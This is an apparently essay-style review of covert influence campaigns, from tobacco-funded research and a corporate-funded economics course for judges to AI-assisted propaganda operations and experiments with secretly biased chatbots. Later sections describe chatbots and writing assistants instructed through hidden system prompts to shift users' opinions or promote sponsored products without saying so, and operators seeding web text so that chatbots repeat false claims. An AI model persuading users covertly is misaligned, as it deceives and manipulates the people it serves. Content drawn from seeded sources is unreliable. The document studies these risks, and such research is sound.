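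Open advertising probably did more than the hidden research to keep people smoking. Blizzard points out that the long decline in smoking began shortly after cigarette advertisements disappeared from American radio and television in 1971. This is only one correlation, and the health warnings of the 1960s may also have taken a while to work. Still, the hidden research was poorly suited to reaching ordinary smokers, since few of them read articles about indoor air.

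Hidden funding gave the companies experts who seemed independent. A regulator would have discounted a tobacco executive's claim that secondhand smoke was harmless, but might have taken the same claim seriously from a professor. Six scientists funded by the indoor air centre testified at government hearings, and all supported the industry's position. A company that could steer users through a chatbot would have a similar advantage, because the chatbot's advice would seem impartial.

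Barnes and Bero's results suggest that hiding the money mattered for readers of the research too. A review's quality did not predict its conclusion, so readers could not have identified the industry's reviews by checking their methods. The most useful clue was the authors' funding, which the industry hid. Nobody appears to have tested how much less persuasive the same articles would have been with the funding disclosed.

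Exposure eventually did the industry considerable harm. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports that the 1998 settlement dissolved the industry's research bodies, and that the companies had to run court-ordered corrections in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* reports that several medical journals now refuse research funded by tobacco companies. But a sponsor that only wants to delay a change does not need to keep its secret forever, and the companies had already sold the cigarettes by the time the files came out.

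## An economics course for American judges that changed their rulings

From 1976 to 1998 an American research centre ran an economics course for sitting federal judges, with money from corporations and conservative foundations. The *Washington Post* reported on the corporate donors in January 1980, so the course was not a covert campaign. But it was a slow, well-funded effort to spread a set of ideas within one institution, and economists have measured its effects far better than anyone has measured those of the Congress for Cultural Freedom or the tobacco industry's hidden research. It therefore gives some idea of what a successful campaign can change, and by how much.

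In *Ideas Have Consequences*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) found that after taking the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and sentenced criminals more severely. The accepted manuscript (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) gives the full methods and results.

### Two weeks by the beach

Henry Manne, a legal scholar, founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges to teach law and economics, an approach to evaluating legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. Suppose a $1,000 fence would prevent a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 injury. The expected loss is $500, so on this view a landowner would not be negligent for going without the fence. Similarly, if the police catch only one offender in ten, the penalty has to be about ten times as large to deter crime as well as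 if they caught every offender.

The institute invited every federal judge to apply. Those who attended stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. Early courses ran six days a week for three weeks, with classes sometimes lasting from nine in the morning until ten at night. Later courses lasted at least two weeks. The lecturers included the Nobel laureates Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. According to *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges*, a history by Butler, a former director, the programme began in Miami and moved to Emory University in 1980. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

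The *Post* counted 105 corporate donors, including Exxon, Ford and Pfizer, and noted that some of them almost always had a case before a federal judge somewhere. The programme was open, but most of the early attendees the *Post* quoted had not known about the corporate money, according to The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*. They said it wouldn't affect their decisions. Manne later recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, which all of them paid. His pitch focused heavily on antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing.

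Manne invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones, but gave them safer subjects. Samuelson usually talked about personal investment. George Priest, who regularly taught on the course, said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Another lecturer, Armen Alchian, told the judges, "I'm trying to change your view of the world".

### Comparing judges with themselves

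Judges who attended differed from those who didn't in ways such as party, with Republican appointees somewhat more likely to go. Ash and colleagues therefore measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, and compared this with the change among judges on the same court who attended in other years. The change among those other judges is their estimate of what would have happened without the course.

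This works only if the year a judge attended had nothing to do with a change in that judge's views. The admissions policy makes that more plausible. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and the institute admitted judges first come, first served, so the queue partly determined when each judge went.

The change in rulings is unlikely to be due to judges taking on different cases after the course, because federal appeals courts, known as circuit courts, assign most cases at random to panels of three judges. Other researchers have questioned how random the assignment is in four of the circuits, but the main results hold without those four. After the course, judges were also no more likely than before to sit on economics cases.

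To measure economic language in judges' opinions, Ash and colleagues started with a list of eleven terms typical of law and economics, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". Judges rarely use these exact terms, so counting them would give most opinions a score of zero. The researchers instead used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "markets" is closer to "economics" than "constitution" is. An opinion scores highly if its vocabulary as a whole is close to the terms on the list, even if it contains none of them.

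### What changed in the courts

The table gives the main results of Ash and colleagues. The second column covers the six years before and after the course for appeals judges, and about five years before and after for trial judges. The last two columns show how the estimates vary with the choice of method.

| Outcome | Effect of the course | 95% margin of error | With judges who never attended as part of the comparison | With every case counted equally |
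|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | +0.36 SD | 0.10 to 0.61 SD | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Appeals votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points | 3 to 29 points | +10 points | No clear effect |
| Prison sentence imposed after conviction | +6 points | 1 to 12 points | +4 points | +7 points |

The effect on language was strongest before 1987, at about half a standard deviation, and disappears when the analysis covers the judges' whole careers. Other judges later learned the same ideas at law school or from their colleagues' opinions, so the course apparently taught its students these ideas sooner. The effect on agency votes did not fade in the same way, and was 17 points over whole careers.

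A 16-point effect would be very large, and the margin of error is wide. Across all judges, the average share of votes against these agencies is also 87 per cent in the manuscript, which leaves little room for a rise of that size. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than the exact figure.

The rise in prison sentences is statistically the most robust result and also the most surprising, since the course hardly covered criminal law. Economic reasoning could also have led judges to imprison fewer people, because prison is expensive and stops people from working. Judges seem to have applied a general way of thinking from the course to criminal cases. Sentences also became about 20 per cent longer, though that estimate is less certain.

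Friedman always opened his lectures by arguing for legalising drugs, and prison sentences rose less for drug crimes, by 5 points compared with 8 for other crimes. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges absorbed the content of the course, but a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Which judges, and when

The most serious doubt is that judges still decided when to apply, and some may have applied because their views were already changing. In most versions of the analysis of agency votes, judges' voting was already shifting in the three years before they attended. This early shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate long-term trend, but Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out that judges' views were already changing. They found no such early shift in judges' language.

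The last two columns of the table raise other doubts. The main analysis leaves out judges who never attended because their opinions and votes were following different trends. This is defensible, but the language result depends on it. The main analysis also gives each judge equal weight in each year, however many cases the judge heard. When every case counts equally, the effects on language and agency votes disappear. This is partly because caseloads grew over time, so counting cases equally gives more weight to later years, when the course had less to add. The results do hold in a version that limits the influence of judges with very few cases.

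The study also cannot separate the effect of the two-week course from the effect of what followed. Judges who had taken the basic course could go on to advanced ones, and the centre kept mailing them material and inviting them to events. Republican appointees who had attended were also more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. The estimates may therefore reflect a long relationship that began with the course, rather than the lectures alone. That combined effect is arguably more useful for judging what a slow campaign can do.

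### What the earlier drafts claimed

Ash, Chen and Naidu revised the study for nearly a decade and dropped several of its most quotable findings. In a 2017 draft, they reported that trained judges gave sentences 20 per cent longer than other judges after a 2005 Supreme Court ruling gave judges more discretion. In a March 2019 draft, they reported "extensive spillovers" of economic ideas to untrained judges who had sat with trained ones, more votes against the tax authority, and greater disparities in sentencing. A 2022 draft still included a finding of more lenient antitrust enforcement.

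The accepted version contains none of these findings. It reports little evidence of spillovers, and its antitrust estimates are mostly too imprecise to interpret because there were so few cases. So nobody has shown that the donors got what Manne emphasised in his pitch.

The estimate of the programme's overall influence also shrank. The Intercept reported in 2018 that the course could account for 28 to 42 per cent of the rise in judicial conservatism. In the accepted version, the figure is about 10 per cent. It is based on an estimate that the course made judges 5 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote in an economics case. Since 40 per cent of circuit judges attended, the average across all judges would have risen by 2 points, out of a total rise of 20. But the margin of error on the 5-point estimate runs from about −9 to +19, so even the 10 per cent figure is little more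 than an illustration.

One headline result, the effect on agency votes, grew from roughly 10 points in the 2019 draft, which used all judges for comparison, to 16 in the accepted version, which used only those who attended the course.

### Persuasion or learning?

A judge who rules differently after a course may have been won over to a cause or may understand the cases better. Econlib's *Ideas Have Consequences*, a 2025 blog post by a participant in a sister programme, argues that the training improved the quality of rulings. An earlier study, cited by Ash and colleagues, gives this some support. It found that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with economics training. Robert Carter, a district judge and self-described social progressive, thought the lecturers' views on race and social policy were "Neanderthal", but said the course had taught him to weigh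 the cost of a social good against the gain.

Other results fit this reading less well. Judges did not use more statistical language after the course, and may have used less, so they seem to have picked up economic concepts rather than the field's tools for testing claims. Later judges also did not cite opinions by judges who had taken the course more often. Naidu told The Intercept that a course based on the economics of 2018 would have produced a different view of policy from one based on the economics of the 1970s. If so, the economics the judges learned was real but depended on who chose the syllabus.

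Ash and colleagues suggest that academic rigour made the course more persuasive, and they draw on a theoretical model by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica to explain how. Suppose 30 of every 100 regulations do more harm than good, and a judge will strike one down only if it is at least 50% likely to be harmful. With no further information, the judge strikes down none. An economist who dislikes regulation offers a test that flags all 30 harmful regulations and 30 of the 70 sound ones. Each flagged regulation is 50% likely to be harmful, so the judge strikes down all 60.

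The judge in this example knows that the economist is biased and exactly how the test works. The economist never lies about a result and influences the judge only by choosing the test. A sponsor in this position doesn't need to hide, as long as the audience trusts the expert to report whatever the analysis shows.

The course's history fits this idea, since it still had more applicants than places for years after the *Post* named its donors. Similar courses have continued with much more disclosure. The federal courts' *Report of Privately Funded Seminars* (2009) lists 3M, BP America and the American Petroleum Institute among the funders of a 2007 economics institute for judges. The Center for Public Integrity found that about 11 per cent of federal judges attended at least one sponsored seminar between July 2008 and 2012. But nobody has tested whether the original course would have had less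 effect on judges who knew who was paying.

### A few hundred people with power over everyone else

The United States has roughly 180 circuit judges and 680 district judges, so 40 per cent of them is only about 340 people. A programme that small could give each of them two weeks of teaching by famous economists, which no magazine or radio station could do for its audience.

The judges' position increased the course's influence. They hold office for life, so a change of outlook at 50 can affect decisions for decades. They have considerable discretion when the law is unclear, and one of them said that the course had given him "a principled basis for deciding close cases". The Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1 per cent of circuit court decisions, and the rest become precedents that later judges in the same circuit must follow. The CIA also aimed at a small elite when it funded intellectuals,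 but an essay in *Encounter* had no legal force.

Between 1976 and 2005, circuit judges who had taken the course voted in 84,286 decisions and wrote the main opinion in 28,720 of them. Later circuit court decisions cited those opinions more than 300,000 times. These figures measure the course's reach rather than its effect on rulings. The judges would have decided most of the cases the same way without the course, and one changed vote on a three-judge panel alters the outcome only if the other two judges disagree.

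When the course did change a decision, though, the ruling could influence judges who had never taken the course or even heard of it. In a 1993 case, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted local companies to pay for a new water supply after the area's groundwater became contaminated. Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" and objected to its "unrestrained spending discretion". Other courts have since cited the ruling more than 200 times, but Jolly might have ruled the same way without Manne's teaching.

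## Covert influence operations that already use AI

Covert influence on social media became a public worry after the 2016 American presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company linked to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, had posed as ordinary Americans online. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, at the agency's height 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week, reaching an estimated 126 million users on Facebook alone. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found no measurable link between exposure to the agency's tweets and changes in people's attitudes or votes. The study doesn't cover Facebook, or effects that might take years to appear.

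Language models have since made that kind of writing very cheap to produce. Much of the public evidence on how operators use them comes from OpenAI, which bans ChatGPT accounts it links to covert campaigns and describes how they were used. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation called Dark Clark and an Iranian one called Bogus Bylines.

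### A false research centre in Latin America

Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its most elaborate asset was the Social Research Center, a front organisation of a familiar Cold War type. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region, and its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. The operators hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees produced much of the centre's published research themselves. AI therefore had little to do with that work.

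The operators used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, including reports for their superiors, and less often for fake material, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which is why OpenAI thinks the group controlled the centre. OpenAI also saw signs of a connection to Politology, reportedly a successor to Prigozhin's influence network. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over that network.

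The fakes included supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes a clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released another clip, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

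The episode that spread furthest began in Peru. The operators told their superiors that they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

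The school event, the press coverage and the politician's response are on the public record, but the account of how the schools were tricked comes from the operators. The politician may not have needed much persuading, since many Poles already reviled Bandera. OpenAI says the fake drew on existing tensions between Poles and Ukrainians and also added to them.

Other claims in the reports were false. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they hadn't caused, much as Stasi officers did with the AIDS story. Like the archives of older campaigns, the reports are better evidence of what operators did than of what effect it had. A China-linked operation exposed in 2025 used ChatGPT to write its performance review, according to WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The procedures it described closely matched the social media activity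 OpenAI could see.

### Journalists who did not exist

Bogus Bylines used seven invented journalists to offer articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, to real publications. The operation used ChatGPT to polish the articles, prepare pitches to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles at about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, dated between July 2025 and October 2026. NPR cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists at Middle East Monitor, a British site. One persona didn't have to fool an editor, because it posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

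AI probably mattered more to this operation than to Dark Clark. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. OpenAI could not identify who was responsible, but thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire.

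The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views or replies. By contrast, one of the outlets that published their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI checked the campaigns that the banned accounts had mentioned, and those that placed stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

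The likely reason is that a new account has no audience and strangers have no reason to trust it, while a publication already has readers and some credibility. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more content and translate it but does not solve their main problem, distribution. Russian operators have long understood this. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that they placed a false persona's articles on independent news sites in 2016, recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020, and secretly paid American influencers in 2024.

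OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 according to how far their messages spread. Most it has tracked scored 1 or 2, but Bogus Bylines scored 4 and Dark Clark 5. The ratings measure only reach, and they can be misleading even about that. An outlet's follower count is closer to an upper limit on an article's audience than an estimate of it, and the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI counts fact-checks and official denials as signs of success, although people who see a denial also learn that the story is false. It also based an earlier rating of a Russian operation on media "partnerships" that were later found to be probably fictional.

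### Complaints about data centres

The China-linked campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) are more typical. The operators of the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and posted comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, often alongside links to genuine news stories. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American trade and technology policy. Its operators told ChatGPT to draw cartoons of President Trump and to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. A connected set of accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

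OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had caught on with real users, and put "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category. OpenAI had a stake in this case, since it needs data centres and was a target. But its findings don't support the idea that China created American opposition to data centres. Many Americans were already worried about their electricity bills, and few seem to have seen the posts.

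OpenAI's evidence also covers only people who use its models. The company reports that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese models running on local computers, which OpenAI cannot monitor. The operations it catches may therefore be less careful than the ones it misses.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of sexually abusing a student. It was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The real former student denied the allegation, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

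Independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for fake whistleblower videos. Storm-1516 had made a similar accusation against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in the previous election cycle. The operation has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026).

The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested AI tools by asking whether Talarico had faced accusations of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both repeated the false claim. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, also repeated it, though the sources it cited didn't mention any such accusations.

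Brandt blames a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Until journalists investigated the video, a chatbot searching for the accusation would mostly have found people spreading it. People may also trust a chatbot's answer more than a post from an unknown account, because the answer looks researched.

The harm is hard to judge without knowing how many voters asked chatbots about the rumour. Anyone who asked NewsGuard's question had presumably already heard the rumour, so the chatbots probably did more to confirm it than to spread it. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to influence the chatbots or did so by luck.

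### Writing for chatbots to read

Other operators do seem to be writing for machines. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm that counted Israel's government among its clients invented an American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. In just over a week, the institute published more than 100 reports without named authors, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. A chatbot might draw on any of these reports, even though few people would read so many from an unknown institute.

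Text like this can influence a chatbot if a company trains the underlying model on it, or if the chatbot finds it while searching the web to answer a question. The effect can be much faster through search, because the text can change answers as soon as the chatbot finds it.

Recent tests give conflicting results on how well seeding works. GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). On contested subjects, each model repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. But Greene and Shapiro found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier studies suggested, especially in reply to general questions about Ukraine (*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*,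 2026). When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies exaggerated the problem mainly because they tested only a few models on a few questions.

Both results could be right, because GDI deliberately chose topics that reliable sources had neglected. Seeding seems to work best on subjects that hardly anyone else has written about, and few people are likely to ask about most of those. A norm is a much harder target, because a few hundred planted reports would compete with the enormous amount already written about marriage, work or religion.

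### More output, but how much persuasion?

DiResta, who has long studied online propaganda, concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to write articles in bulk.

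There is fairly strong evidence that AI helps covert operations produce more content. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after DCWeekly, a Russian-backed site that posed as a news outlet, began using AI. The site's output doubled and its articles stayed as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*.

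AI-written propaganda can also persuade its readers. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed Americans either real foreign propaganda or articles by GPT-3, a model that is now very old. The AI articles made readers more likely to agree with the propaganda's claims. When a person improved the instructions or picked out the best articles, the AI articles were in some conditions as persuasive as the real propaganda. The experiment provides little evidence about what a campaign does to a whole population, because people in a survey read what they are given, while a real operation first has to find readers.

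Linvill and a Clemson colleague, Patrick Warren, have tried measuring what people talk about instead of what they believe. In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), they describe their study of 11 stories that Storm-1516 invented about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Many of the stories contained a word that people hadn't associated with Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count how often it appeared in posts about him before and after the story came out. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of about 8 per cent of all posts about Zelenskyy on X.

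The words were so rare in posts about Zelenskyy beforehand that the campaign almost certainly caused the increase. Most covert campaigns have no such baseline, so their effects are harder to estimate. But the count presumably also includes any posts that mocked or debunked a story. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake the talk for public opinion. That is plausible, but a count of posts can't show that any policymaker was misled.

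### Slow campaigns or quick ones?

Most of these operations timed their content to current events. Storm-1516 released the Talarico video during early voting, and Dark Clark released its water company recording during protests. The Iranian network published more after the US-Iran war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

*Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) found that a recent Russian-aligned campaign could spread false stories faster, more cheaply and in greater numbers than Soviet-era campaigns. The KGB's false story about AIDS took two years to get from an Indian newspaper to a Soviet one. An operator who can use modern technology to reach hundreds of thousands of people in a day has less reason to wait years for any one story to spread.

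Quick stories can still repeat one theme over a long period. The 11 stories about Zelenskyy came out over a year and a half, and all of them portrayed him as corrupt. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, an established finding that repetition makes claims seem truer. The Clemson study covered the week after each story, so it can't show whether the stories together changed what people thought of Zelenskyy.

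In their work reports, the operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" also discussed longer-term plans to build persistent accounts with believable daily lives and to win trust by posting about lifestyle and current affairs. These plans were mostly about growing an audience and avoiding bans. They don't describe a belief or custom that the operators hoped to change over the years.

The AI-assisted operation closest to a slow cultural campaign is the International Burke Institute, the subject of OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). People in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute's website. The institute called itself an expert community based in Israel, and claimed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*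 reports that the institute also listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

The institute also published an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and made Russia look good. This was more ambitious than a false story about a politician, because anyone who adopted the index would be judging countries by a standard that a covert sponsor had chosen. But the institute's website was only about 18 months old when OpenAI exposed it, and its posts typically had few views. OpenAI thought the institute's audience mattered less than its infrastructure, which its operators could have expanded over time.

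The Cipher Brief's opinion article *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) argues that the worldwide spread of free Chinese AI models will be the largest influence operation in history. If those models favour Beijing's views and millions of people consult them for years, the influence could be slow and cultural. But the developers are publicly known, so the operation would be covert only if they had hidden a political purpose in the models. The article is also a forecast, and wide adoption would show that many people used the models, not that the models influenced them.

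The lack of a confirmed slow campaign is only weak evidence that none exists. OpenAI discovered the Burke Institute's operation while investigating AI-generated social media posts, and Linvill says the Dark Clark operators were caught partly because they used AI as a shortcut. A patient sponsor that ran its own model would give OpenAI neither kind of clue.

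## Experiments in which chatbots pushed opinions without saying so

Covert operators who write with AI still have to find readers. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has readers, and can change what the chatbot tells them by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a crude example of what people fear. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began putting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments.

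Few users could have mistaken that for neutral advice. The greater worry is an AI system that favors one side too subtly for its users to notice. In short experiments, a hidden slant has shifted opinions by a fair amount, but when Velez and colleagues tested one for eight weeks in ordinary use, opinions shifted very little.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

The first short experiments used writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested continuations whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to suggest text arguing either that social media was good or that it was bad.

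People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unaided writers. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which suggests that participants hadn't simply accepted convenient text to finish a paid task. More than half of them called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, even when the assistant disagreed with them.

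*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 2,582 people and newer models, in two experiments described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Compared with the opinions they had given weeks earlier, people with the assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group did not change. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according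 to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Some participants in the first experiment read the AI's arguments as a plain list before they wrote. The list changed their opinions less than the assistant changed its users' opinions, so part of the effect came from writing with the assistant. The opinions of the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of its suggested words also shifted. This finding is less secure than the main one because these users chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the others to begin with.

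*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how an AI assistant's suggestions could influence people who reject them. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then spent their time deciding whether they agreed with a suggestion, and built on it if they did. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit.

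Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told some participants in the second experiment that the assistant was biased, either before the task or straight after it. Neither warning reduced the shift. But warnings did work in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), in which ChatGPT tried to talk Americans out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. The strongest of the study's messages about the chatbot's bias made it 28 per cent less persuasive.

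The task may explain the difference. Someone arguing with a chatbot can discount its claims, whereas a writer shown a suggestion has to respond to it within seconds. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which tested hidden arguments about defence spending, reports that spotting the bias gave people little protection, although those who knew more about AI were somewhat harder to influence.

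The autocomplete studies measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they can't show how long the shift lasts. Naaman told Science News that flipping an American election would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. For autocomplete to do that, those people would have to write about the election with a biased assistant, and the shift would have to last until election day.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

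In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting effects. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. After rating each act, the participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change their ratings of four of the acts without saying so, and for the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

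The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, the ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and were 6.81 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed.

A lasting change in moral judgements would be closer to a change in norms than a new opinion about fracking is, but 53 people are too few to establish one. The result for strictness comes from only 26 of them, because the rest gave no low ratings for the chatbot to raise. At the follow-up, the average rating from those 26 had a margin of error of about 0.8 points.

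Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. Teng and colleagues chose a sample big enough to detect large effects. If only large estimates can reach statistical significance, a significant result will often overstate a smaller true effect. According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the change between the end of the chat and the follow-up was not statistically significant in either direction. Participants were about 23 on average and came from one university's mailing lists and advertisements, so older or less educated people might react differently.

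Some problems would remain even with a larger sample. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own because they partly reflect mood or chance. The comparison acts would not reveal this drift, since high and low ratings among them move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. But their comparison chats were about unrelated subjects, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the act for five minutes.

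Participants liked both kinds of chatbot equally and found them equally convincing, so Teng and colleagues concluded that they were unaware of the persuasion. That evidence is indirect, since a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a better test. In its experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep, and some used a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored titles and hide that it was doing so. The researchers asked participants which products they thought the system had promoted and checked their answers against the list of sponsored ones.

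### How well chatbots persuade when they argue openly

Chatbots that argue openly can now be more persuasive than very skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000. In another test, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

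Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. In experiments before recent national elections, about a third of the initial shift in opinion from talking with a chatbot remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

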